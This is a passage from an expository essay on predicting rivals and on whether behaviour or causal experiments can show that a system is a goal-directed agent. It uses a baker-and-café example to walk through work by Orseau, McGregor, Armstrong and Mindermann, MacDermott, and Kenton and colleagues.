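The baker can also use the imaginary rounds to include other information. If she thinks matching is profitable and that the owner knows it, she might start with nine imaginary matches and one hold, which would raise the forecast to 16/18, or about 0.89. The forecast also depends on which actions she lists. If she adds "undercut the bakery", with one imaginary round for each of the three actions, the forecast for a match drops to 8/11, or about 0.73, although the café has never undercut anyone.

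Because the distribution is fixed, the order of the rounds doesn't affect the forecast. The forecast probability of a match is 0.8 whether the café held its price in the first round or in the last, just after wages rose. Even if the higher wages mean that the café will never match again, the forecast is still 0.5 after six more holds.

Fictitious play also assumes that the other agent doesn't react to the predictor. Suppose a woman uses it to play matching pennies, and she wins when the coins match. She shows whichever side she thinks her rival is more likely to show, or heads if the two are equally likely. Her rival knows this and always shows the opposite side. In the first round she shows heads and he shows tails. That raises her probability for tails to 2/3, so she shows tails and he shows heads. The record is now even, so she shows heads again and he shows tails. She loses every round,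 but her probability for heads stays between 1/3 and 1/2, and nothing in her method alerts her to the problem.

She would do better to condition her forecast on the previous round, since her rival alternates. But he could work out that forecast too. Albrecht and Stone note that early methods assumed fixed behaviour to avoid the work of tracking changes, and that an agent that adapts may itself be modelling others.

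### Getting the probability from the rival's own problem

In *Adversarial Risk Analysis* (2009), David Ríos Insua, Jesús Ríos and David Banks propose a framework for decisions against intelligent opponents, with business competition and national defence in mind. The decision maker still maximises expected utility, using her probabilities for what the rival will do. She can derive those probabilities by analysing the rival's own decision problem, even if she knows little about the rival's goals and beliefs.

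Suppose the baker is unsure how much the café now earns from discounting, and treats every value of that figure, D, from £30 to £50 a day as equally likely. She also has no idea what probability, q, the owner gives to a discount by the bakery, so she treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Full price is worth 60 − 30q to the café. The baker draws a value for D and one for q, and works out what an owner with those values would do. If D is £35 and q is 0.5, full price is worth £45, so the owner charges it. If D is £48 and q is 0.6, full price is worth £42, so the owner discounts.

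The baker repeats this several thousand times and uses the share of draws that lead to a discount as her p. With these ranges, the share is about 1/3, so she charges full price and expects about £50.

Whether the baker should discount depends heavily on what she thinks the owner believes about her. If she is sure that q is at least 0.6, p rises to 0.7 and she should discount. She could replace her guess about q with a model of how the owner predicts the bakery, but that model would need a guess about what the owner thinks she believes. In practice, the analyst stops when she has no more information to add and uses a broad distribution for whatever remains uncertain.

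Adversarial risk analysis is a middle position between Harsanyi and his critics. Like Kadane and Larkey, the baker doesn't use equilibrium. She and the owner don't need shared probabilities, and the owner doesn't need to know anything about her. But she keeps the information that Harsanyi accused Kadane and Larkey of discarding, because she assumes in every draw that the owner does what the owner thinks is best.

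It is much less of a compromise between the two ways of predicting, because the forecast comes from the café's options and uses the rationality assumption in full. The probability of 1/3 reflects the baker's ignorance of D and q, not any tendency of the owner to make mistakes. If the baker learned both figures, p would become 0 or 1, unless the two options were worth exactly the same.

She can weaken the assumption by allowing for other ways of choosing. If she gives a probability of 0.2 to the owner picking prices at random, p becomes 0.8 × 1/3 + 0.2 × 0.5, or about 0.37. In *Note—Modeling Semirational Competitive Behavior* (1983), a comment on the Kadane and Larkey exchange with particular attention to bidding, Michael Rothkopf proposed a similar approach, using models in which a competitor's behaviour depends on both a rational analysis of the situation and other factors.

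### When people respond to a new policy

The main objection to relying on a record comes from economics. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976), Robert Lucas criticised the large statistical models that economists used to advise governments. Economists fitted equations for spending, investment and wages to past data, then used them to predict the effects of new policies. Lucas argued that the equations reflected the choices people had found best under the policies they expected at the time. A new policy changes which choices are best, so the old equations may no longer hold.

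Consumer spending was one of his examples. Households spend more of a rise in income if they expect it to last, so an equation fitted to temporary rises would predict too little extra spending after a permanent tax cut.

The baker could make the same mistake. Suppose she has held 20 one-day sales, and the café matched her price in two of them. Fictitious play gives a probability of 3/22, or about 0.14, that it will match the next cut. She concludes that she can safely lower her price for good. But the café ignored most of her sales because reprinting its menu costs £100, while losing customers costs it only £15 a day. If her cut is permanent, the café will lose more than £100 within a week, so it matches her price.

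The record was accurate, and the owner had the same goals and the same way of choosing as before. The forecast failed because the baker did something new and the owner took account of it. A baker who had predicted from the café's options and knew the two costs would have expected the café to match any cut that was going to last seven days or more.

A defender of prediction by mechanism can reply that the baker's model was too simple. The rule "the café matches cuts that will last at least seven days" maps inputs to outputs and captures the response without mentioning what anyone wants. The formal theory supports this reply. One of Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's subintentional models, which leave out goals, can predict the café's response if it depends only on what the café has observed.

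This reply shows that a mechanism can include a response to a new policy, but the baker still has to find the right rule. All 20 of her sales lasted one day, so they are consistent with the café matching longer price cuts after seven days, after 30, or never. To decide between these rules, she would need the café's instructions to its staff or a record of how similar cafés reacted to longer cuts.

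Predicting from options still assumes stability, but in the café's costs, its goals and the owner's way of choosing rather than in its behaviour. If the owner hands the business to a nephew who cares more about a quiet life than about profit, the calculation with the menu will fail too. It will also fail if the baker has the costs wrong, and she may have had to estimate them from the same 20 sales.

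### Stability in place of rationality

Someone who treats a rival as an uncertain event can predict the rival without assuming it is rational, as the baker does in fictitious play. She can use the same method for an owner who maximises profit, an owner who reliably chooses badly, and software with no goals.

She doesn't have to assume open options either. "The café matches" and "the café holds" are both on her list because she doesn't know which will happen, just as "rain" and "no rain" would be, and both can stay there even if the café's price is already settled. She can also do without the autonomy assumption. If she obtains the password to the café's software and reads tomorrow's price, her p moves to 0 or 1. If she uses the password to change the price, she has to count that among her own actions and use a separate p for each thing she might do.

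The café's responsiveness is harder to ignore. Kadane and Larkey's view allows for it, because the baker can assign one probability to the café matching a one-day sale and another to it matching a permanent price cut. But the view doesn't provide those probabilities. If she gets them from fictitious play, she assumes that the café won't respond to anything that changes between rounds, including her own behaviour.

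She assumes little about the café itself, but she has to assume that whatever produced the record is still producing the café's prices, and that the record includes cases similar enough to the one she wants to predict. The second assumption can be hard to meet. Eight rounds for each of five lengths of cut, at each of four wage levels, would take 160 price cuts, many lasting weeks.

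## Whether behaviour alone can show that a system is an agent

A baker who has only a record of the café's prices doesn't know whether a fixed rule or an owner with goals set them. She wants to know because a rise in wages would affect the prices differently in each case. Several researchers have asked whether she could find out from the record alone.

### Comparing two descriptions by Bayes' rule

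Orseau and colleagues compare two descriptions of the same behaviour. A "device" description gives a rule from inputs to outputs. An "agent" description gives a goal and assumes that the system mostly takes the best action for it. The observer works out how probable each description makes the system's actions, given its inputs. If these probabilities are M_d for the device and M_g for the agent, and she thought the two equally likely beforehand, then Bayes' rule gives

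P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

Suppose the baker assumes the café's software has a 5 percent chance of failing to match. While matching paid £60, the rule and the softmax forecast for a profit-seeking owner both gave a match a probability of about 0.95, so the baker could not distinguish them from any number of matches. After wages rose, the softmax forecast fell to 0.27, while the rule's stayed at 0.95. Three matches in a row then favour the rule by (0.95 / 0.27)³, or about 44 to 1.

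Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a triangle that an experimenter moves around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The devices they consider react only to their own last move and to what is in the next cell. With four possible moves and six kinds of cell, there are 24 situations. If a situation has come up n times and the triangle took a certain action m of those times, the probability of that action next time is (m + 1)/(n + 4). This is the baker's formula for fictitious play, with four actions instead of two.

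Each of their agents wants to reach one of the four balloons, and takes a best step towards it with a fixed but unknown probability. The observer estimates this probability with the baker's original formula, replacing matches with best steps.

The agent description can give the triangle's behaviour a higher probability than the device description does, because it has fewer unknowns. Suppose the triangle makes 20 moves, each the only best step towards the red balloon. The agent description gives this path a probability of at least 1/4 × 1/21, or 1/84. The 1/4 comes from not knowing which balloon the triangle is heading for, and the 1/21 from not knowing how reliable it is. Suppose also that the path takes the triangle through four situations five times each, and that it always makes the same move in each. The device description treats these as four separate habits, all unknown at the start,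 so it gives the path a probability of (1/56)⁴, or about one in ten million.

Probabilities this small are easier to compare as negative log likelihoods, −ln M, where a lower number means a better description. If two descriptions differ by d, the odds are eᵈ to 1 in favour of the one with the lower number. The table gives the results for five paths, with the odds calculated from the likelihoods.

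| What the triangle does | Device | Agent | Odds, starting from equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | about 290 million to 1 for device |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | about 110 billion to 1 for device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | about 940 to 1 for agent |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 | about 98,000 to 1 for agent |
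| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | about 12 to 1 for device |

The roundabout path is stronger evidence of a goal than the direct one. Orseau and colleagues explain that the balloon on that path is hard to reach, which makes up for the detours.

For random moves, the method gives "device" a probability of 0.92, but this doesn't show that "device" describes them well. Treating each move as the roll of a fair four-sided die gives 100 moves a negative log likelihood of 100 × ln 4, or 138.6, which is better than either description achieves. The probability is still high because the method assumes that one of its two descriptions is right.

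### How the verdict depends on the observer

The observer does not have to start with equal odds. If she thinks only one moving triangle in a thousand has a goal, she will put the probability of a goal at just under one half after seeing the triangle go straight to a balloon. A longer path would usually convince her, because the evidence accumulates while her starting odds stay the same.

More evidence can't make up for a description the observer left out. On another path, the triangle heads for one balloon, then turns round before reaching it and goes to the green one. If the agent description assumes that goals can't change, it scores 92.14 and the device description scores 64.49. Lower scores are better, so this favours the device by about a trillion to 1. If the agent description allows occasional changes of goal, it scores 30.30 on the same path, and the odds become about 700 trillion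 to 1 for the agent.

The wall-follower might similarly be reclassified as an agent if the test included the goal of avoiding walls. Orseau and colleagues admit that it is tempting to describe this triangle as having that goal, but the only goals their test allows for agents involve balloons.

An observer could try to avoid such gaps by considering every rule a computer can follow and giving shorter programs more weight, an option Orseau and colleagues discuss. This creates a different problem, because one of those programs is an interpreter that takes a goal and works out the best action for it. Every agent is therefore also a device, whose program is longer by the length of the interpreter. If the interpreter is 200 bits long, the odds in favour of "agent" can never exceed 2²⁰⁰ to 1, however long the observer watches.

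That cap is less binding if the observer also penalises programs that take a long time to run. But this penalty counts every calculation a device makes and none of the planning an agent does, so almost anything may now look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating with an extra penalty on agent descriptions, for example by doubling the penalty for the length of a goal. They don't derive the size of this correction, and they call the resulting probability subjective. It measures how much sense it makes for a particular observer to describe the system as an agent.

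### Every system fits some goal

Testing whether a system's behaviour is the best possible for some goal depends less on the observer, but it can't show that the system is an agent. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) shows that every system passes this test.

One approach assumes that a theorist knows exactly how a system would respond to every sequence of inputs, which is more than any record could show. The theorist then attributes to the system a belief about its surroundings and a notion of success. The attribution is permissible, even if the belief is false, if the system's behaviour maximises the probability that this belief assigns to success occurring at least once.

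Every system has at least one permissible attribution, though it may be trivial. For example, if we attribute to a system the belief that it will succeed whatever it does, then everything it does is optimal. For a deterministic system, a theorist can always find a better attribution, under which the system's actual behaviour is the only optimal one. The theorist does this by attributing the belief that any departure from that behaviour would make success impossible. The café's software can then be described as an owner who wants to stay in business and believes that she will be ruined the first time she fails to match a cut above 5 percent.

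Partly random behaviour can't be uniquely optimal for a goal, because it mixes several deterministic policies, and if the mixture is optimal, each of those policies is too. So the systems whose behaviour a goal can fully determine are exactly the deterministic ones. This conflicts with the expectation that a test for agency would pick out systems with open options.

Even when an attribution isn't trivial, it may not be the only sensible one. McGregor and colleagues give an abstract example, which a telephone call can illustrate. A woman needs to get a message to a friend once. Her first attempt has a 0.9 probability of success. He goes home if it succeeds and stays at his office if it fails. Without knowing whether it succeeded, she rings the office.

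An observer could conclude that the woman believes her friend is at the office, or that she thinks he is probably at home but doesn't care about that case because he would already have the message. Both accounts predict the same call. The paper proves that the observer can always keep the first kind of attribution up to date if he revises the woman's beliefs as if she had not yet succeeded, whether or not she has.

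McGregor and colleagues call their result about deterministic systems, in a sense, a "no-go theorem", and see it as a challenge to Orseau and colleagues' method. In the formal companion, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025), they point out that this method starts with well-defined classes of agents and non-agents, and question whether behaviour can separate the two even in principle.

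The theorem doesn't refute the Bayesian comparison, which measures how well a goal predicts behaviour, not just whether some goal fits. McGregor and colleagues accept that they can't say which attributions are better, and they doubt that the "ruined if she does anything else" kind would ever be useful. But the theorem does mean that only the observer's weights can exclude such goals.

Knowing what happens inside a system narrows the choice of interpretation but doesn't settle it. In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022), Biehl and Virgo take a machine whose internal states are known and interpret each state as a belief about some hidden part of the world. They require these beliefs to change by Bayes' rule as inputs arrive, and the machine's output to be the best action for a goal, given its current belief.

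In one example, a machine's internal state is a number between 0 and 1. Each input changes the number by a fixed formula, and the machine outputs 1 if the number is below 0.1188 and 2 otherwise. These rules completely describe the mechanism, but the number also behaves exactly like the probability that a hidden switch is in a certain position, and the outputs are optimal for a known planning problem about that switch. The switch and the problem's rewards need not exist outside this interpretation.

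Biehl and Virgo test whether an interpretation of a machine is consistent, not whether it predicts better than the mechanical description. They propose defining an agent as a machine together with an interpretation, so the machine alone isn't an agent. A machine can have many consistent interpretations, and they don't rank them.

### Why simplicity doesn't single out a goal

Ranking attributions by length does little to rule out the belief that any departure from a rule means ruin. The belief seems contrived, but an observer who has already written down the rule needs only another line or two to add it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that this problem is general.

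An agent can be modelled as a reward function R, which specifies what it wants, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner includes all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the policy π and looks for a pair that produces it, so that p(R) = π. Every reward function belongs to some such pair, because one possible planner produces π whatever the reward.

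Suppose the café's owner matches the bakery's cuts before wages rise and holds her price afterwards. Three quite different descriptions fit this policy:

| Description of the café | Before (match £60, hold £45) | After (match £40, hold £45) |
|---|---|---|
| Wants profit and picks the best option | 60 against 45: matches | 40 against 45: holds |
| Wants losses and picks the worst option | −60 against −45: matches | −40 against −45: holds |
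| Wants nothing and follows a rule: match at the old wages, hold at the new | matches | holds |

The owner who wants losses but always picks the worst option for her goal makes the same choices as the profit-seeker, because her reward and her way of choosing are both reversed and the two changes cancel. The same thing happens in the softmax rule, where the probability of an option depends on β × U, which stays the same if both β and U change sign.

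The reversed description is hardly longer than the original, since a program needs only a few extra instructions to add two minus signs. The description with no goal is also short, because it contains only the policy. Another short description treats the agent as perfectly rational and gives it a reward of 1 for doing what π prescribes and 0 for anything else. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that such descriptions are always among the shortest that fit the behaviour, as long as the programming language can express a few basic operations briefly. Someone could design a language in which the correct description is the shortest, but they would already need to know which description is correct.

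They also argue, informally, that the description most people would accept is longer than these. In one experiment they cite, the amount people would pay for goods depended on irrelevant digits from their social security numbers. A sensible observer would say that these people valued the goods about as much as anyone else and that the digits biased them. Writing this down requires specifying how strong the bias is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. It is shorter to say that people with certain digits really do want chocolate more.

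None of this makes the baker's forecasts less accurate. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that when two theories make identical predictions, no data will change their relative probability, and either can be used for prediction. If the baker knows the owner's whole policy, she will forecast the same prices whether she treats the owner as a profit-seeker, an incompetent loss-seeker or a rule.

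The difference matters once the baker has to act for the owner. Suppose the owner goes on holiday and asks the baker to run the café as the owner would want. For the profit-seeker, the baker should make as much money as possible. For the loss-seeker, she should lose as much as possible, and if the café has no goals, it doesn't matter what she does. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to quantify the risk. If the baker can't rule out any reward function, then whatever policy she follows, there is some reward function by which she does at least half as badly as anyone could.

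To get an answer, the observer has to add what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about the planner or the reward that no observation can supply. Assuming that better options are more likely to be chosen than worse ones rules out the owner who picks the worst option. Assuming that she cares about money, and not about matching for its own sake, rules out the reward of 1 for following π. The observer can rule out the description with no goal by requiring the choice to depend on the reward, but that assumes what the observer wanted to find out.

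The softmax rule is the usual assumption, but it misses systematic mistakes such as the lemonade seller's. Other researchers have included particular biases in their models, such as giving too little weight to the distant future, and inferred them along with the preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann hope weaker assumptions will be enough.

They add that people judge each other's goals and mistakes all the time and often agree. Since the result applies to people too, people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation alone. Stich's idea that we measure others against ourselves would explain where some of these assumptions come from and why they may be a poor guide to systems unlike us.

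The triangle experiments had clear results because Orseau and colleagues had made assumptions of this kind. They allowed only four goals, each a place on the grid, and left out the goal of doing exactly what the triangle does. If they had included it, the triangle running in circles could have counted as an agent too.

### Scoring how goal-directed a system is

MacDermott and colleagues give up the question of whether a system is an agent and measure instead how far a given goal helps to predict it. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), compares the best softmax prediction with a blind guess. For a single choice between n options it is

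MEG = max over β of E[ln P_β(a) − ln(1/n)]

Here P_β(a) is the softmax probability of the action a, and E is the average over what the system actually does. The formula uses the softmax rule because it gives the most random of all the policies that achieve the goal equally well, and so assumes the least about the agent beyond how well it achieves the goal.

For the mouse that goes towards the cheese 80 percent of the time, the best softmax prediction has an average log probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for two options, and one that moves at random scores zero. Scores add up over repeated choices, so ten choices at 80 percent give 1.9, which means that the choices are typically about 7 times as probable under the softmax prediction as under a coin toss. A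 system scores zero for any goal that it can't affect.

The score uses the best β, positive or negative, so a goal and its opposite get the same score. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues think this suits a measure of how unlikely the result is to be an accident, but they mention that one could make the score negative for systems that do worse than chance.

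MEG also compares the goal only with chance, not with a fixed rule. Before wages rose, the café's software always matched and matching always paid more, so it scored 0.69 for profit, the same as a careful owner. After the rise, it reliably made the less profitable choice, yet it also scores 0.69 on those days alone. The difference shows only when both periods go into the same calculation. If half the days come from each, the best single β is about 0.09 per pound and the software's score falls to 0.11, while an owner who always charges the more profitable price still scores 0.69.

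If the observer doesn't know the goal, she can search a whole class of goals and take the highest score. The class must not include goals about the system's own actions, since every deterministic system gets the maximum score for the goal of doing what it does. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that scoring a language model on the text it writes wouldn't be very insightful. They recommend goals about the results of actions, such as where the mouse ends up.

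They tested this on a simulated grid of four rows and ten columns, where an agent must get from one corner to another along the edge of a cliff while wind sometimes blows it off course. Its score fell towards zero as they made more of its moves random. They then made the task easier by extending the target from one square to as many as four. The agent still played perfectly, but its score for the official target fell, because many other ways of moving would also have reached it. The search over unknown goals kept giving a high score because the agent always headed for the nearest target squares, so a narrower goal than the official one described its behaviour better.

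### Objections to the score

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), Rajcic and Søgaard argue that such scores can't be objective. They begin with cases where every action serves the goal equally well. If there is no cheese in the grid, no path is better than another for finding it, so wandering looks the same as searching. If a black hole will swallow the mouse whichever way it turns, every move is optimal for a mouse that wants to be swallowed.

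These cases are a stronger objection to the informal idea that a system has a goal if its behaviour is optimal for that goal than they are to the formula. When all n options are worth the same, the softmax rule gives each a probability of 1/n for any β, so the score is zero. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that, in the missing-cheese case, zero is also the highest score any behaviour could get, which makes all behaviours equally goal-directed. That is true, but a score of zero means only that the behaviour provides no evidence of the goal, and MacDermott and colleagues warn that a lack of evidence doesn't show a lack of goals.

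A more serious worry than the odd cases is that a lack of ability can look like the lack of a goal. A mouse that badly wants cheese but can't smell it will wander about and score zero. Rajcic and Søgaard mention a 2025 proposal by Everitt and colleagues that might help, which is to measure first what a system can do and then ask how fully it uses those abilities for the task. This method requires separate tests of ability as well as a record of the behaviour.

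Rajcic and Søgaard also consider two mice that want the same cheese and can see each other move. If one walks away from it, the other has to decide whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. MEG needs a causal diagram with no loops, and Rajcic and Søgaard argue that mice who respond to each other create one. Giving each round of moves its own place in the diagram would remove the loop, much as MacDermott and colleagues do for one mouse that moves twice. The score would then treat the other mouse's habits as fixed. This is a real limitation for the baker, since the café's habits may depend on her own.

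MacDermott and colleagues suggest that looking inside a system may eventually reveal its goals more reliably than observing its behaviour. Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt this. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's internal weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks can implement the same goal in too many ways for a classifier to recognise it, but they acknowledge that their classifiers may have been inadequate.

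Their most general objection is that goals have no natural level of detail. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, any food, or an end to its hunger. MacDermott and colleagues list the choice of what to measure as a limitation. They also prove that if the mouse's moves can affect its hunger only through the cheese, its score for the cheese is at least as high as its score for hunger. A mouse that wants only to be full would therefore also have a high score for the cheese.

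Rajcic and Søgaard infer that a score describes how well a system fits the model someone has chosen for it. They don't object to using such scores as a practical tool, provided researchers state their assumptions and keep to suitable settings. An observer could distinguish some of the mouse's candidate goals by replacing the cheese with bread, but not by recording more of the same runs.

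## Whether experiments can show that a system is an agent

Replacing the cheese with bread is an experiment, and an experiment can distinguish between explanations that fit the same record equally well. The rise in wages happened to do this for the baker by showing that the café's software did not factor in profit. Kenton and colleagues use experiments of this kind to define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects.

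They see two advantages over Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents and devices. That comparison uses only a system's behaviour, so it may count something as an agent when its behaviour is optimal by accident. It also works poorly for a system that makes a single choice between two options, because the behaviour is so simple that describing it in terms of a goal doesn't make the description shorter. An experimenter can still check whether such a system would choose differently if the consequences changed.

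### Chance nodes and decision nodes

A causal graph represents variables as nodes, with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. Each node's value is given by an equation, based on the values of the nodes that point to it and some random noise. For a mouse on an icy floor, the equation for its position determines the square where it ends up from the direction in which it aimed and a random slip. Intervening on a variable means replacing its equation and leaving the others unchanged, for example by picking up the mouse and putting it on the left-hand square.

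Influence diagrams use the same graphs to represent decisions. Chance nodes represent ordinary events, and utility nodes measure what the agent wants. Both have equations, but decision nodes do not. The arrows into a decision node show what the agent knows when it acts, and the agent may choose any rule for turning that information into an action.

An influence diagram represents choice by leaving decision nodes without an equation. To solve the diagram, an analyst finds the rule that gives the agent the highest expected utility and uses it as the missing equation, which makes the diagram an ordinary causal graph. But whoever draws the diagram has to say beforehand which nodes are decisions. If the baker draws the café's price as a decision when a fixed rule sets it, she will work out what a rational owner would charge and forecast the wrong price. Kenton and colleagues want to use experiments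 to determine which nodes are decisions.

### The mouse on the ice

In their main example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and aims left or right. It lands where it aims with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. A mouse that aims right gets the cheese if both are on the right, or if it slips to the left and the cheese happens to be there:

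0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

Aiming left succeeds with probability 0.30 and aiming right with probability 0.70, so the mouse should aim right. If an experimenter then puts the cheese on the left with probability 0.9, these probabilities swap, and a mouse that learns this starts aiming left. The mouse should also switch sides if the floor becomes so slippery that it usually lands on the side opposite to where it aimed.

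| Lands where it aims | Cheese on the right | Success aiming right | Success aiming left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

To represent these changes, Kenton and colleagues give every variable a second node, called a mechanism node, which holds the rule for that variable. The mechanism node for the mouse's position holds the 0.75, the one for the cheese holds the 0.9, and the one for the mouse's aim holds the mouse's policy.

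Researchers who study causes usually assume that mechanisms are independent of one another. For example, air temperature depends on altitude in the same way in every country, however mountainous. The mouse's policy violates this assumption because it depends on where the cheese tends to be. Kenton and colleagues draw an arrow from the mechanism that determines the cheese's location to the mouse's policy, and they treat such arrows as the sign of an agent.

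### How the algorithm finds a decision

The algorithm holds every node fixed except two, varies one of them, and draws an arrow from it to the other if the other changes. For the mouse, it draws arrows to the policy from the iciness of the floor and from the distribution of the cheese.

It then separates what the mouse wants from what is only a means. If the experimenter hands out the cheese at random, wherever the mouse lands, and the mouse stops adjusting to the ice, then its position mattered only as a way of getting cheese. Getting the cheese trivially passes the same test as something the mouse wants, because it leads to nothing further in the diagram.

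The algorithm also checks whether the mouse adapts because of what its action does. The experimenter can make the mouse land in a random place regardless of where it aims. If the mouse's policy then no longer depends on where the cheese is, the mouse had been adjusting its aim to get the cheese. The algorithm labels the aim a decision and getting the cheese a utility.

This partly answers Rajcic and Søgaard's objection that a mouse running to the cheese may want cheese or may only want to stop being hungry. An experimenter could add a node for hunger and feed the mouse so well that the cheese made no difference to its hunger. If the mouse still followed the cheese, it would want the cheese itself.

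However, the answer holds only for the variables in the diagram. If the diagram leaves out the cheese, the algorithm labels the mouse's position as the utility. Kenton and colleagues show the same dependence with a thermometer, its blueprint and the correctness of its readings. When the diagram includes all three, the blueprint is a decision and correctness is the utility. The thermometer becomes the decision if the blueprint is left out, and the utility if correctness is left out.

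The number of agents can also depend on what the diagram includes. In a common design for learning systems, one program, the critic, predicts the reward from each action, and another, the actor, takes the action with the highest prediction. If the experimenter changes what the actions lead to, the critic's predictions change. The actor's rule stays the same as long as the critic's rule does, because the actor chooses only by the critic's predictions. The algorithm therefore finds two agents with different goals. A diagram that leaves out the critic shows a single agent whose goal is reward, and Kenton and colleagues accept both diagrams as accurate. *Discovering Agents* therefore doesn't settle for the baker whether the café and its owner are one agent or two. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) applies a version of the same models to groups.

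### Translating between causes and choices

Kenton and colleagues prove three theorems about these diagrams. One is that the algorithm recovers the correct influence diagram from the experiments. Another is that converting an influence diagram into a causal graph with mechanism nodes and back gives the original diagram. The third is that converting such a causal graph into an influence diagram and back gives the original graph, as long as the graph comes from a system that meets the theorems' assumptions and every mechanism that responds to another is the policy of a decision. If a mechanism that isn't a policy responds to another, the causal graph can contain dependencies that the influence diagram cannot show, so the diagram can hide a system's influence on the people who use it.

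Kenton and colleagues describe the causal graph as a physical representation of the system and the influence diagram as a decision-theoretic one. In the influence diagram, the mouse is free to choose any rule, while in the causal graph, the floor and the cheese determine the rule it adopts. The influence diagram omits the equation for this rule because the analyst can work it out from the rest of the diagram. Since both diagrams describe the same mouse, the omission doesn't imply that anything in the mouse is uncaused. When the theorems' conditions hold, a determinist can therefore use decision nodes to describe a choice without contradiction.

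The conditions are demanding, though. The main one is that every agent responds to every intervention with the policy that is best for it, given what the others do. This includes the full rationality assumption and also requires agents to find out about each intervention. Agents must break ties the same way every time, so that they don't switch policies for no reason. The experimenter must be able to impose any deterministic rule on any node. Only decisions may respond to other mechanisms for the sake of their effects, and each agent's decisions must lead to its own utility, separately from everyone else's.

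The algorithm can find decisions with less than this. It needs a diagram that includes something the agent wants, or a means to it, and interventions that change which policy is best in a way the agent can respond to. But it may then also label some nodes as decisions when they aren't.

Two of Kenton and colleagues' examples violate the last of the strict conditions. When a person and a robot share one goal, the algorithm wrongly merges them into a single agent. It also misses an agent whose action affects its utility only through its reputation. For example, thieves may stay away from shops whose owners chase them, but if the chase itself doesn't change a shopkeeper's takings, the algorithm would label it a chance node. This is a serious gap for anyone predicting rivals, who often act to build a reputation.

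Experiments don't remove the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann found either. An owner who wants profit and chooses well would respond to every experiment exactly like one who wants losses and chooses badly. The algorithm can find that profit matters to the café's price, but the baker has to assume that the owner chooses well to conclude that she wants more profit.

### The rock, the thermostat and the frozen policy

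The rock that blocks a pipe fails the test, and the thermostat passes only if its designers are counted as part of the system. Kenton and colleagues take the same view of most policies produced by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn reward. Moving the cheese before training leads to a different policy, but moving it after training has ended doesn't change the policy. The training process is therefore an agent, but the trained policy in general isn't.

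Tom Everitt, one of Kenton's co-authors, applies this to a spinal reflex in a discussion below their online summary. The reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, so he sees it as reflecting a decision by evolution. He distinguishes systems that inherit their agency this way from "proper agents", such as people, who can adapt to a new environment without evolving again.

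Inherited agency is enough for some forecasts. Someone who predicts a trained policy by its options will often be right, as long as she uses the consequences its actions had during training. If she uses their current consequences instead, she will go wrong, as the baker did when wages rose and nobody had reviewed the software.

Whether a policy counts as frozen or adaptive also depends on the choice of diagram. The café's later program reads the wage bill every morning and posts the more profitable price. If the diagram treats wages as part of the mechanism that determines profit, a rise in wages changes the program's rule for responding to the bakery, so the price is a decision. If wages are instead a node that the program observes, its rule already covers every level of wages, and a rise leaves the rule unchanged. The experimenter would then have to change how profit depends on wages. Because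 the program's formula for profit is fixed, its rule would stay the same, so the price is a chance node on that diagram.

### What counts as awareness of a change

The definition requires a system to respond to changes it is aware of. Kenton and colleagues imagine repeated trials to avoid presupposing the mind that the test is supposed to detect. Someone puts the mouse back on the ice many times, and it can adapt only on the basis of earlier trials. The mouse can learn about a change to a mechanism because it lasts through all the trials, but a change to one variable in one trial comes without warning. The policy is the behavior the mouse settles into after it has finished learning, and none of this requires the mouse to be conscious.

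A negative result is hard to interpret. If the mouse still goes to the right after the cheese has moved, it may not be an agent, or it may be an agent that learns slowly or doesn't like cheese.

Ryan Carey, commenting on the summary, objects that an experimenter must first know what counts as a policy, and which of its causes count as representing the effects of an action. He asks whether an ant's decision to fight comes from a representation of a desire to save its queen, and doubts that such questions have objectively right answers. Everitt replies that repetition provides a natural division between ordinary variables, which are the events within each round, and mechanisms, which are the rules behind those events. This works well for a mouse that repeats the same trial a thousand times, but many of the ant's battles happen only once.

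Roman Leventov criticises the division itself in a response to Kenton and colleagues. He thinks it is dangerous to assume that policies stay fixed within a round, because people can change their policy after a single event, and rivals who know this take it into account. The café's owner might hear about the new wage at noon and change her price by one o'clock. Leventov also argues that a mechanism exists only in the modeller's imagination if nobody can intervene on it and it can be observed only through the variable it governs.

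Everitt responds to doubts about practicality by saying that the experiment only needs to be possible in principle. He thinks its main value is to make arguments about agents precise, and he agrees that nobody can yet run an algorithm that lists the agents in an environment. *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)*, a later abstract by Kenton et al., is more careful than the original and says that the algorithm discovers agents "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions".

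This is a good defence of the definition, but it doesn't give the baker a method. She can't raise the café's wages or cut the link between its price and its profit, so she has to wait for a change she didn't cause and hope that nothing else changes at the same time.

### What a system must know in order to adapt

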